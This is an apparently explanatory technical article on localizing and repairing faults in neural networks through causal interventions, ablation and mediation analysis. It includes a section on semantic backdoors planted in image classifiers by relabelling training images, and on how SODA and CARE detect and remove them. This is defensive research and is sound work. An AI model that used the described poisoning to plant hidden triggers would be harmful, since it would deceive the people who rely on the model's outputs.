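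These rates are estimates from samples, not proofs. If none of 10,000 independently drawn inputs violates the property, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% at the 95% confidence level. For the first network, 65 of the sampled violations remained. The check on correct inputs is also lenient, because a network can change its advice without violating the property being tested.

In their own comparisons, Sun and colleagues found that CARE did better than three existing methods. It reduced the backdoor's success by 99.9% on two image classifiers, compared with 19.3% for Usman and colleagues' NNrepair. Its lead over Sotoudeh and Thakur's provable repair method was much smaller (99.6% to 97.4% on the aircraft networks), and CARE lost slightly more accuracy. Later independent tests of CARE gave different results.

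### Does the choice of neurons matter?

The search might have succeeded even with neurons other than those CARE selected, so Sun and colleagues repeated all twelve repairs with three alternatives. They let the search change the neurons with the largest gradients, randomly chosen neurons, or every weight in the network. The gradient and random selections each contained as many neurons as CARE's.

Sun and colleagues revised the paper in July 2022 after fixing a bug in the input sampling range for one aircraft network. Some averages in the revised text still match the old figures, so the averages below are calculated from the corrected results for individual networks. Each cell gives the average reduction in misbehaviour, followed by the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

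| Task | CARE | Gradient | Random | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (6 repairs) | 61.9%, 1.5 | 73.6%, 17.8 | 73.7%, 11.8 | 67.8%, 20.1 |
| Backdoors (3 repairs) | 99.5%, −0.1 | 27.4%, 0.2 | 6.4%, 2.3 | 36.2%, 0.4 |
| Safety (3 repairs) | 99.8%, 0.0 | 35.7%, 0.0 | 24.4%, 0.0 | 74.2%, 0.0 |

CARE improved fairness less than the alternatives did, but they lost so much accuracy that it is hard to call most of them repairs. A network that gives everybody the same prediction is perfectly fair by this measure but useless. All six random repairs and five of the six gradient repairs exceeded CARE's own 3-point limit on accuracy loss. The exception was the bank network, where gradient selection reduced unfairness by 93.0% with a 2.3-point loss of accuracy, close to CARE's 94.9% with a 1.3-point loss.

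CARE might have done better on fairness with a definition that identified neurons carrying the protected attribute. The experiment doesn't show whether it would have, because it used the values of α chosen for CARE. A higher α might have given the other selections smaller improvements with a tolerable loss of accuracy, and raising α is the recommended step in CARE's procedure when accuracy drops too far.

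The backdoor results are the clearest evidence for the method. On the traffic-sign classifier, CARE removed the backdoor completely, while gradient selection reduced its success by 1.7% and random selection by 0.5%. All three used the same number of neurons and the same search, so the choice of neurons evidently mattered a great deal. However, CARE considered only dense layers, and the description of the random selection mentions the same α and number of neurons but not the same layers. If the random neurons came from the whole network, part of CARE's lead is due to the choice of layer rather than the interventions.

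On safety, CARE also led on all three networks, but the gradient selection reduced violations by 92.5% on one of them. The other methods' results are fragile. On the network affected by the bug, the fix lowered the gradient selection's reduction in violations from 99.3% to 14.5%, and raised the reduction from letting the search change every neuron from 34.8% to 90.7%. CARE's result hardly changed. Because each task has only three networks, the change in the gradient selection's result shifts its average by almost 30 percentage points.

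For fairness, the gradient arm differed from CARE in the quantity it measured as well as the method. Sun and colleagues took the gradient of the *favourable output*, but a neuron can have a large effect on everyone's predicted income without affecting men and women differently. Changing its weights would then reduce accuracy without improving fairness. A proper comparison would have used the gradient of the difference in output between the paired records.

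When the search covered all the neurons, Sun and colleagues gave it no more time than CARE, although it had about ten times as many weights to adjust, and they note that it had not converged when it stopped. Its poor results therefore show that localization helps a particle swarm with a fixed time limit, but not that a longer search or a different optimizer would need localization.

Sun and colleagues averaged results over five runs wherever chance was involved, including when they selected neurons at random, but did not report the spread. Five random draws of 13 neurons out of 124 are too few to show how often a random selection would match CARE. The gap between CARE and random selection on backdoors is probably too large for luck to explain, but luck might matter on fairness.

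The most important omission is a suspiciousness score, which would choose neurons by how their activity correlates with failure. None of the four selections did this, so the experiment doesn't test interventions against correlation, the approach Sun and colleagues argue against. NNrepair chooses neurons by observing activity, but it also uses a constraint solver and repairs a single layer, so any of these could explain its weaker results. CARE sets the value of one neuron at a time, so its scores can't reveal neurons that matter only as a group.

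### Backdoors without a visible trigger

The group's 2024 paper applies causal scores to a harder problem, semantic backdoors. The attacker relabels some training images that share a rare natural feature, for example by labelling green cars as frogs, without changing the images themselves. The trained network then classifies green cars as frogs. The defender has only clean images, which may not include any green cars.

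This creates a problem for scores that force a neuron to values within its observed range. If none of the available images activates the neuron for "green car", its observed range is close to zero and so is its apparent effect. SODA, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, therefore shifts each neuron from whatever value it has:

| E[ yc ] − E[ yc | do(h = a·h + b) ] |

Here yc is the score of class c, and the outer bars mean the absolute value. In the experiments a and b are both 1, so the intervention adds 1 to the activation. Unlike CARE's formula, this one compares the result with the network's ordinary behaviour, and it needs only one intervention per neuron and image.

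SODA applies this to the last dense layer. If each class score is a plain weighted sum of that layer's neurons, adding 1 to a neuron changes each score by exactly the weight between them, on every image. The causal score is then the absolute value of that weight, which can be read from the model file without running the network. This would also explain why it works for neurons that clean images never activate.

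SODA finds the attacker's target class by comparing the pattern of neuron scores for each class with the average pattern for the other classes. In a digit classifier trained to label an 8 on a blue background as a 3, the correlation was 0.45 for class 3, the target, and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the others. SODA then looks for the victim class, whose clean images give the target class an unusually high score. In a test on 21 networks, it correctly identified the target and victim in all 14 that had a backdoor and flagged none of the 7 clean ones. A leave-one-out score, which measures the effect of removing a neuron, found only 3 of the 14.

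Sun and colleagues also checked whether their score picks out the right neurons. They called a neuron guilty if its activation stood out on images with the backdoor feature but not on clean ones, and benign if the reverse was true. The causal score selected 90.3% of the guilty neurons and 26.7% of the benign ones, while the alternative based on influence estimation selected 63.2% of the guilty and 76.4% of the benign. The difference is large, and the check shows that the causal score, computed from clean images, agrees with activation data that a defender would not normally have. It does not show that the guilty neurons cause the misclassification, because guilt was defined by a correlation between activation and failure.

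To remove the backdoor, SODA first turns about 100 clean images of the victim class into images that the network assigns to the target class. It then retrains the weights on the paths through the selected neurons for at most five passes over these images and 5% of the training data, using ordinary gradient descent instead of CARE's particle swarm. The attack's success rate, which had averaged 97.2%, fell to zero on all 14 networks. Accuracy fell by 2 points on average and by 4.9 at most.

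SODA's ability to detect backdoors depended on which layer it analysed. On two networks with backdoors, it succeeded when it analysed the last layer or another deep one. It found one of the two backdoors when it analysed a middle layer and neither when it analysed a shallow layer, even though the shallow-layer analysis took almost ten hours per network instead of under a minute. Sun and colleagues think that early layers capture low-level features that have less influence on the output.

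Unlike CARE's evaluation, the 2024 paper's evaluation of the removal step does not include a comparison with randomly chosen neurons. It compares SODA with five other defences. One of these retrains the whole last layer, and it brought the attack success rate below 15% on only four of the 14 networks, but it did not train on SODA's reconstructed images. Retraining randomly chosen neurons on those images would have shown how much of SODA's success came from its causal scores.

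## Ablation and the choice of replacement value

Ablation raises the same problem as CARE's unspecified value b. Researchers use ablation to see what a network does without a neuron. But the next layer still needs a number from that neuron, so they have to supply one, and the measured effect depends on which number they choose.

Suppose a neuron h outputs 5 on every input, and the failure score is y = |h − 5|. The score is always 0, so the network never fails. Replacing h with its mean changes nothing, because the mean is 5. Replacing it with zero raises y to 5 on every input. Ranking neurons by the effect of zeroing them therefore ranks h first for repair, unless another neuron has a larger effect, even though the network has no failures to fix.

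### Four replacement values

The effect of an ablation is the average failure score with the replacement in place, minus the ordinary average:

E[ y | do(h = replacement) ] − E[ y ]

Researchers mostly use four replacements, and each answers a different question.

| Ablation | Intervention | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | do(h = 0) | What happens if the neuron sends nothing to the next layer? |
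| Mean | do(h = E[h(x)]) | What happens if the neuron gives its average value on every input? |
| Resample | do(h = h(x′)), where x′ is another input drawn at random | What happens if the neuron's values are realistic but unrelated to the current input? |
| Optimal | do(h = a*), where a* is the constant that harms performance least | How well could the network do with no information from this neuron? |

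Zero is the right choice if the repair will delete the neuron, because deleting a neuron is the same as setting its output to zero. Otherwise, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. In the example, the constant 5 works like a bias for the next layer. Zero ablation correctly shows that the network depends on it, but a neuron with the same output on every input can't explain why some inputs fail and others pass.

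McGrath and colleagues note that mean ablation uses the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many activations. Both remove only what varies between inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) say in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this helps isolate one task from general processing such as grammar. But it can also mislead someone choosing which neurons to repair. If every image in the sample carries a backdoor trigger, a neuron that detects the trigger has much the same activation on all of them. Replacing that activation with its mean, or with its value on another image from the sample, will have almost no effect. The replacement values should therefore come from inputs the network handles correctly.

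Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the optimal constant. If M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x, a) its output with h held at a, and L a loss that measures the difference between the two, then

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[ L( M(x, a), M(x) ) ]

Li and Janson argue that ablation can do harm in two ways. It deletes the information the neuron carried about the input, and the experimenter wants to measure the effect of this deletion. But the replacement can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network then treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals it never met in training. No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss than a*, the best constant, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants and can't be lower than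 the smallest of them. Any loss above that minimum must therefore come from spoofing.

On a task in which the language model GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of its loss under resample ablation and 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation. So most of the loss measured by the usual methods came from the replacement values they used rather than from removing the component.

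Li and Janson's definition needs a change for repair. On failing inputs, M(x) is the wrong answer, so the constant that best preserves it does not help. The repairer can instead look for the constant a that minimizes E[ y | do(h = a) ]. The minimum shows how much of the failure a constant output from this neuron could remove. The original definition still makes sense on passing inputs, where it estimates how much correct behaviour depends on the neuron's information.

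### Values that later layers never meet

Suppose a neuron's output h is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the rest, and the score is y = ReLU(1 − |h − 5|). The score is above zero only when h is between 4 and 6, so it is 0 on every input the network receives. Zero ablation and resampling both leave it at 0. Mean ablation sets h to 5, which raises y to 1 on every input. The network would produce this failure if h were 5, but without the ablation h is always 0 or 10.

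Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such cases pernicious because the intervention activates a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Other unusual values are harmless, for instance when the next layer's weights cancel the change, so that nothing later in the network responds to it. The researchers found that three common intervention methods all produced activations shifted from normal ones, but they caution that this doesn't by itself invalidate the methods' results.

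Resampling avoids unusual values for one neuron but can still create unusual combinations. If two neurons always have the same activation and y = |h1 − h2|, resampling h1 alone makes their activations differ and produces a failure that never occurs in use. Grant and colleagues prove this more generally. Suppose that the normal activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the origin. Enough swaps like this will produce a point outside almost any shape. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because it contains every combination of values within the neurons' ranges.

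Unusual values can reverse the sign of an effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied the same name-completion task, in which John and Mary go to the office, John gives somebody a book, and the model should answer "Mary". They disrupted the input by either swapping one name for the other or adding large random noise to the model's representation of it. When they added noise, one attention head (a component that moves information between words) appeared to make the answers worse, although earlier work had found that it helps. Swapping names did not produce this result. Noise also disturbed the heads that copy the answer, reducing their attention to the correct name from 58% on normal sentences to 26%, with 21% on the other name. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but they think the concern applies to any intervention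 that creates unfamiliar activations, including ablation. If ablation misled a repairer in this way, they would disable a component that was helping.

In the image classifiers tested in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, so zero is not always the worst choice. One likely reason is that many ReLU neurons output zero on a large share of inputs, so later layers often receive that value.

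The danger also depends on the layer. When the failure score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, an unusual replacement value in that layer cannot disturb later neurons because there are none, but the choice of value can still change the ranking.

### Logits, probabilities and violation rates

The effect also depends on the outcome measure. Suppose a backdoored classifier has two classes, and on some image the attacker's target class has a logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) 10 points above the correct class. Ablating a neuron cuts this lead to 4, which is a large effect on the logit difference. But the probability of the target class falls only from 99.995% to 98.2%, and the attack's success rate doesn't change, because the classifier still predicts the target class.

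A fall in probability can also be too small to detect when the probability starts near zero. Zhang and Nanda looked for two heads known to lower the score of the correct name. In their sentences with a swapped name, the correct name had an average probability of only 3%, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. They counted a head as detected if it lowered the probability by at least 2.7 points, and they missed one of the two because it lowered it by only 2.2. They detected both when they measured the difference between the logits of the two names instead.

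They prefer this difference to a single logit because a component that raises every name's score equally doesn't change which name scores highest. If CARE's target-class score for backdoors is a logit, CARE could rank a neuron highly just because it raises every class's logit equally. With more than two classes, the repairer can subtract the average logit from the target class's logit. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options, since a component can support the correct answer by lowering the others.

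A violation rate can improve for a bad reason. A classifier so damaged that it assigns every image to one wrong class has a backdoor success rate of zero, provided that class isn't the attacker's target. *Test, then Route* (2026) guards against a similar problem in language models. It counts a changed answer only if the two permitted answers together keep at least 30% of the probability, and it reports a graded measure alongside:

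R = (LD after patching − LD before) / (LD of the donor − LD before)

LD is the difference between the two answers' logits, and the donor is the input that supplied the replacement activation. R is 0 if patching left LD unchanged and 1 if it moved LD to the donor's value.

Sometimes the choice of measure matters little. *Weight Patching* (2026) located important components in an 8-billion-parameter model on a task about capital cities, once by similarity to an internal activation pattern and once by the shift in the whole output distribution. The two maps looked nearly identical. This is only one visual comparison on one task, though, and Zhang and Nanda's missed head shows that measures can disagree. It makes sense to use a difference in logits to choose neurons, and the violation rate and break rate to judge the finished repair.

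### Averages that hide an effect

Suppose ablating a neuron raises the failure score by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average effect is zero and the neuron looks irrelevant. *AtP* (2024), on a fast way of locating behaviour in language models, measures how far this has happened with a cancellation ratio, where I(x) is the effect on input x:

1 − | Σ I(x) | / Σ | I(x) |

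The ratio is 1 here, and it would be 0 if all the effects had the same sign. *AtP* reports that effects often cancel, so it averages their absolute values. This keeps the neuron from being overlooked, but a repairer also needs to know which inputs got better and which got worse.

The earlier network with 100 inputs shows why. There y = ReLU(h1 − 1), and neuron h1, which is 2 on the 20 failing inputs and 1 or 0 on the 80 passing ones, causes every failure. These are the changes in average y when something else replaces its activation:

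| Replacement for h1 | Failing inputs | Passing inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Mean of all inputs (0.7) | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Resampled from all inputs | −0.8 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Resampled from passing inputs | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Mean of failing inputs (2) | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.8 |

Resampling from all inputs gives the neuron an average effect of exactly zero. It changes which inputs fail but not how many, since 20% of the replacement values are still 2. The separate columns for failing and passing inputs show the effect, and a repair depends on both. A large fall on failing inputs is evidence that changing the neuron could remove the failure, and a rise on passing inputs is evidence that changing it could break correct behaviour.

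Dividing inputs into failing and passing may still be too coarse. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that most units in image classifiers contribute to only some of the classes, so averaging a unit's effect over all classes makes it look unimportant. If a network confuses wolves with dogs and also misreads traffic signs, the repairer should measure each unit's effect on the two failures separately.

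In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues analyze one class at a time. They remove or weaken a neuron's outgoing connections, measure the change in the logits, and use a t-test to decide whether the average change differs from zero. They consider a neuron harmful if removing it improves the class's score, and they repair the network by switching off the harmful neurons. But a t-test on the average can't detect a neuron that helps on half of a class's images and does equal harm on the others.

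### Removing transistors from a processor

Even a carefully measured ablation may reveal little about what a component does. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using a processor that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 from early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. In a simulation with 3,510 transistors, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the machine could still start each of three video games.

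Disabling a single transistor stopped all three games for 1,560 of the transistors, two games for 200, one game for 186, and none for 1,565. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a transistor needed for just one of these games may well be needed for other games.

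"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled transistors in a simulated processor. As with ablating a neuron, this required choosing a replacement value and an outcome to measure. The experiment forced each transistor's input high, which left the transistor permanently on, and the paper does not report the result of leaving it off. The outcome was whether the processor drew the first frame of a game, so a transistor that mattered only later in play would count as having no effect.

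A repairer doesn't always need to know a neuron's function, but can still make two mistakes when choosing neurons by their effects. The first is to choose a neuron for its large effect on the failure without checking that its effect on passing inputs is small. Almost half of the transistors had the largest possible effect on Donkey Kong, but changing them would have stopped the other games as well. The second is to use too narrow a sample of passing inputs, which can make a neuron seem specific to the failure when it isn't, just as three games were too few to show what the 186 transistors were for.

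The comparison between the processor and a neural network is limited because engineers designed the processor, while a network acquires its weights in training. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalizing too readily from processors to brains. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation. Similarly, someone repairing a network could measure the effects of ablation on one narrow kind of failure at a time.

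### Checking a ranking against other replacement values

The choice of replacement value can change rankings considerably. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one, to find those that take over when others are ablated. This ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with the mean, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ahmad and colleagues report much greater stability, with 98% to 100% of the neurons they identified recurring in all of their repeated experiments. However, they varied only how much they weakened the connections, so every intervention pushed the neuron's contribution towards zero, and none tested a mean or resampled value.

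A repairer could check a ranking as follows:

1. Choose one kind of failure, collect failing inputs and a varied set of passing inputs, and split each set into two random halves. Use a difference in logits as the failure score where possible.
2. Ablate each candidate neuron with zero, with its mean on passing inputs, and with values resampled from passing inputs. Record the effects on failing and passing inputs separately.
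3. For each replacement, rank the neurons by how much the failure score falls on failing inputs, and count how many of the top neurons the three lists share. For 13 neurons out of 124, as in CARE's census network, two random lists would share between one and two on average.
4. Compare the lists from the two halves of the data under the same replacement. If they differ as much as the lists from different replacements, the sample is too small to tell whether the replacement matters.
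5. Look at the activations of any neuron whose rank changes sharply. A nearly constant activation far from zero makes zero ablation suspect, while two separate clusters make the mean suspect. Check too whether the ablation pushes later neurons outside their normal range. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, pairs zero ablation with a diagnostic of this kind, while acknowledging that it only detects the problem.
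6. Prefer neurons that stay near the top under all three replacements and have little effect on passing inputs. If the lists still disagree, go by the replacement closest to what the repair will do, such as zero for deleting a neuron.

With 100 failing and 100 passing inputs, applying the three ablations to each of 124 neurons takes 74,400 runs of the network, or about 12 minutes at the speed CARE reached on the census network. Optimal ablation needs a separate search for each neuron's constant, so it is better reserved for the neurons that remain candidates after the other three ablations.

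## Direct and indirect effects of a neuron

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with an uninformative value. A repairer can often use the neuron's activation on a passing input instead, because many failing inputs have a similar one that passes, such as the same image without the white square or the same digit without fog. The change from one input to the other causes the failure, and in a feed-forward network it can affect the output only through hidden neurons. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of this effect goes through a particular neuron. The change in the input is the cause, the failure score is the outcome, and the neuron is the mediator, an intermediate variable that the cause affects and that in turn affects the outcome.

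### Pearl's definitions

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) discusses a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore act on the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

Let t be 1 if the patient gets the drug and 0 if not, m(t) the amount of aspirin that the patient then takes, and y(t, m) the outcome. For the change from t = 0 to t = 1, Pearl's definitions are:

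- total effect = y(1, m(1)) − y(0, m(0))
- natural direct effect = y(1, m(0)) − y(0, m(0)), where the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as without it
- natural indirect effect = y(0, m(1)) − y(0, m(0)), where the patient gets no drug but takes as much aspirin as with it

Averaging over patients, or over a network's inputs, gives the average effects. Pearl calls these effects natural because the mediator keeps a value that the individual patient would have had. A *controlled* direct effect holds the mediator at the same level for every patient.

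This distinction explains why CARE's fairness score was highest for the wrong neuron in the earlier example, the one that had nothing to do with gender. CARE holds a neuron at a constant b and measures the gap between two records that differ only in gender. This gap is the size of a controlled direct effect, the part of gender's influence that bypasses the neuron.

Doctors cannot usually measure natural effects, because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. Much of Pearl's paper concerns the assumptions needed to estimate them. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that networks don't have this problem. In a feed-forward network, no weight connects the input straight to the output, so the "direct" effect is the input's effect on the output through the other neurons.

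In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Suppose m = 2t and y = t + 3m. Changing t from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 7, so the total effect is 7. If t changes to 1 but m stays at 0, y rises to 1, which is the direct effect. If t stays at 0 but m changes to 2, the value it takes when t = 1, y rises to 6, which is the indirect effect.

### A necessary neuron with no indirect effect

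Now suppose that m = t and y = t · m:

| t | m | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (starting point) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | total effect = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | direct effect = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | indirect effect = 0 |

Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. In this example, aspirin alone has no effect either.

A network can do the same with two hidden neurons, k = ReLU(t) and m = ReLU(t), and a failure score y = ReLU(k + m − 1), which equals t · m when t is 0 or 1. A ranking by indirect effect gives m a score of zero, the same as a neuron with no outgoing weights, even though setting m to zero would remove the failure completely.

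The missing effect appears when the change runs the other way. Starting from t = 1, putting m back to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0. Pearl proves that this holds in general:

total effect (0 → 1) = direct effect (0 → 1) − indirect effect (1 → 0)

Here that is 1 = 0 − (−1). The total effect always splits exactly, provided one part is measured forwards and the other backwards.

For a repairer, the two directions are two different experiments. *Restoring* means running the failing input and giving the neuron the value it has on the passing input, which tests whether the failure depends on the bad value. *Inserting* means running the passing input and giving the neuron its value from the failing one, which tests whether the bad value is enough to cause the failure. These are the resulting changes in y for three failure scores:

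| Failure score | Inserting the bad value of m | Restoring the good value of m |
|---|---|---|
| t + 3m, with m = 2t | +6 | −6 |
| t · m, with m = t | 0 | −1 |
| min(1, t + m), with m = t | +1 | 0 |

In the last row, either t or m alone can cause the whole failure. Inserting the bad value of m produces the failure, but restoring m doesn't prevent it because t is still 1. The direct and indirect effects are both 1, so they add up to twice the total effect.

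Restoring is closer to an actual repair, because the repaired network must behave well on the failing input. If restoring has no effect, inserting is worth trying before ruling out a neuron.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

Replacing a neuron's activation with the one it has on another input is called patching. To restore good values in a failing run, the repairer can proceed as follows:

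1. Choose a failing input and a passing input that differs from it as little as possible.
2. Run the network on both, record the two failure scores, and store every candidate neuron's activation on the passing input.
3. Run the failing input again, but replace one neuron's activation with its stored value. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Calculate how much of the difference between the two inputs this has recovered.
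5. Repeat for every candidate neuron and for many pairs of inputs.

The calculation in step 4 is the measure R from *Test, then Route*, with failure scores in place of logit differences:

recovered fraction = (y failing − y patched) / (y failing − y passing)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same fraction, with the probability of the correct answer in place of a failure score. Testing each of the 124 hidden neurons in CARE's census network on 100 pairs would take 12,400 patched runs, which is also the number of samples CARE used.

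Patching correctly handles the fairness example, where h1 carried gender, h2 carried everything else, and the score was h1 + h2. For two records that differ only in gender, copying h1 from one to the other removes the entire difference in score, so the recovered fraction is 1. Copying h2 recovers nothing because h2 has the same activation on both records.

The fraction becomes unreliable when the two inputs have nearly equal scores. Suppose y is a difference in logits, and patching a neuron lowers y by 5 on a pair of inputs whose scores differ by 10, and by 0.3 on a pair whose scores differ by 0.1. The fractions are 50% and 300%, and their average is 175%. Dividing the total change by the total difference gives 5.3/10.1, or 52%, which describes the neuron's effect much better.

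### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to the language model GPT-2. They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make prompts such as "The nurse said that". They measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by that of the pronoun that fits it. In their worked example, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, for a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

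The indirect effect was measured by keeping the word "nurse" and giving one or more neurons at that word the activations they have for "man". In the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the average total effect was 112.3. The same model with random weights had a total effect of 0.12, so the bias came from training.

They then ranked the neurons by their individual indirect effects and patched them in groups, starting from the top. Patching the top 4% had as large an effect as patching all the neurons together, and 57% of these were in the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word at the input) and the first hidden layer.

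For attention heads, they changed "she" to "he" in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Ten of the 144 heads together matched the effect of all 144. These ten were mostly in the middle of the network, unlike the important neurons.

Heads and neurons also differed in how their effects combined. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. The neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another.

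Part of that gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio. Suppose each neuron multiplied the ratio by its own factor, whatever the other neurons did. For a single prompt, separate effects adding up to 4.0 could then compound to as much as e⁴ − 1, or about 54. However, Vig and colleagues report that their findings hold under other measures. In any case, a repairer can't predict the effect of changing a group of neurons by adding up their individual effects. The ranking was still useful, because it led to a small group with the full effect.

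For the heads, the direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect. Vig and colleagues show that this happens when inserting and restoring have equal and opposite effects. That condition fails for t · m. A repairer can check whether it holds for a given neuron by patching in both directions.

Vig and colleagues suggest that mediation analysis could guide the removal of bias, but they did not change any weights. The sentence about the man is a useful source of activations, but a repairer who followed their design would need a different target, because recovering the whole effect would make "he" 13 times as likely as "she" after "The nurse said that". An unbiased model would have a ratio of 1 for the nurse. Moving from 0.14 to 1 is a proportional change of about 6, compared with a total effect of 92.6.

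### Tracing a fact through a language model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a larger version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They used 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Instead of finding a second sentence for comparison, they damaged the first. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

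- In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers store its hidden states. A hidden state is the whole vector of activations for one word or part of a word at one layer.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves.
- In the restored run, the noise remains, but they give one hidden state its clean value.

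The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 on the last part of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, or 47% of the loss. Meng and colleagues then separately restored the outputs of the two kinds of module that add to a hidden state. At the end of the subject's name, restoring feed-forward outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

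A further experiment tested how a restored hidden state affects the answer. It restored a state as before but froze the feed-forward modules at that position at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Freezing the attention modules did not produce this pattern. The clean information in the early layers was therefore reaching the answer through feed-forward modules in later layers. Pearl had proposed such path-specific effects as a generalization of direct and indirect effects, and someone repairing a network could use them to find which later neurons pass on an earlier neuron's bad value.

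Causal tracing restores good values in a run that researchers have deliberately made fail. The results describe how the model handles facts it gets right, and it may get other facts wrong for different reasons. The method is also too coarse to select neurons, because each hidden state contains many activations and, as Hase and colleagues note, researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once. Hase and colleagues also found that tracing results barely predict which layer is best to edit.

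### The passing input can decide which neuron to blame

The small network from the beginning, with output −h2 + h3, shows how much depends on the passing input. At x = 1.5, its output is −1.0 and its failure score is 0.2. A repairer could compare this input with x = 0.5 or with x = 0.2, both of which pass. These are the recovered fractions:

| Passing input | Restore h2 | Restore h3 | Restore both |
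|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 100% | −250% | 100% |
| x = 0.2 | −50% | −250% | 100% |

With x = 0.5, patching identifies h2 as the neuron to repair, and halving its outgoing weight did work across the whole range. With x = 0.2, restoring h2 makes the failure worse. h2's value drops to 0.2 while h3 stays at 0.5, so the output rises to 0.3, above the permitted band. Any passing input from 0.5 to 0.8 gives h2 full credit, and any below 0.3 gives it a negative score. In this network, at least, it is better to choose a passing input close to the failing one.

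Being close isn't always enough. Take the semantic backdoor that makes a classifier label green cars as frogs, and suppose that one neuron responds to green things, another responds to cars, and the failure needs both:

y = ReLU(h_green + h_car − 1)

Both neurons have an activation of 1 on a green car. If the repairer compares it with a red car, restoring the "green" neuron recovers 100% and restoring the "car" neuron recovers nothing, because the "car" neuron has the same activation on both images. If the repairer compares it with a green truck, the results are reversed. Both comparisons are valid, since changing either neuron's value would stop the failure. But a neuron with the same activation on both inputs always scores zero, however much the failure depends on it.

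It therefore makes sense to use several passing inputs that each change a different feature, and to keep their results separate. Averaging over red cars and green trucks would give each neuron 50% and hide the fact that either neuron alone is enough to stop the failure.

There is some evidence of this in language models. When Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with "person" instead of "man" or "woman", the neurons' effects were spread much more evenly over the layers of a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. The team also changed the outcome from "he" and "she" to "they", so the choice of comparison may explain only part of the difference.

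*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies tracing to a language model with a different architecture and uses a real second subject instead of noise. It replaces Michael Jordan with Pelé, so the sport in the answer changes from basketball to soccer. A neuron that responds to athletes in general would presumably have a similar activation for both men, so it would seem to have little effect. Noise could remove the information that Jordan is an athlete and make the same neuron look important. Pelé is probably a better comparison than noise for repairing a model that names the wrong sport, but he wouldn't help with repairing one that doesn't recognize Jordan as an athlete at all.

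### Counterfactual repair and NSGA-III

Mediation through single neurons seems to have had little influence on repair methods so far. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) follows Meng and colleagues' procedure, including the noise, to find where masked diffusion models process the subject of a fact. Like the original procedure, it restores hidden states rather than neurons.

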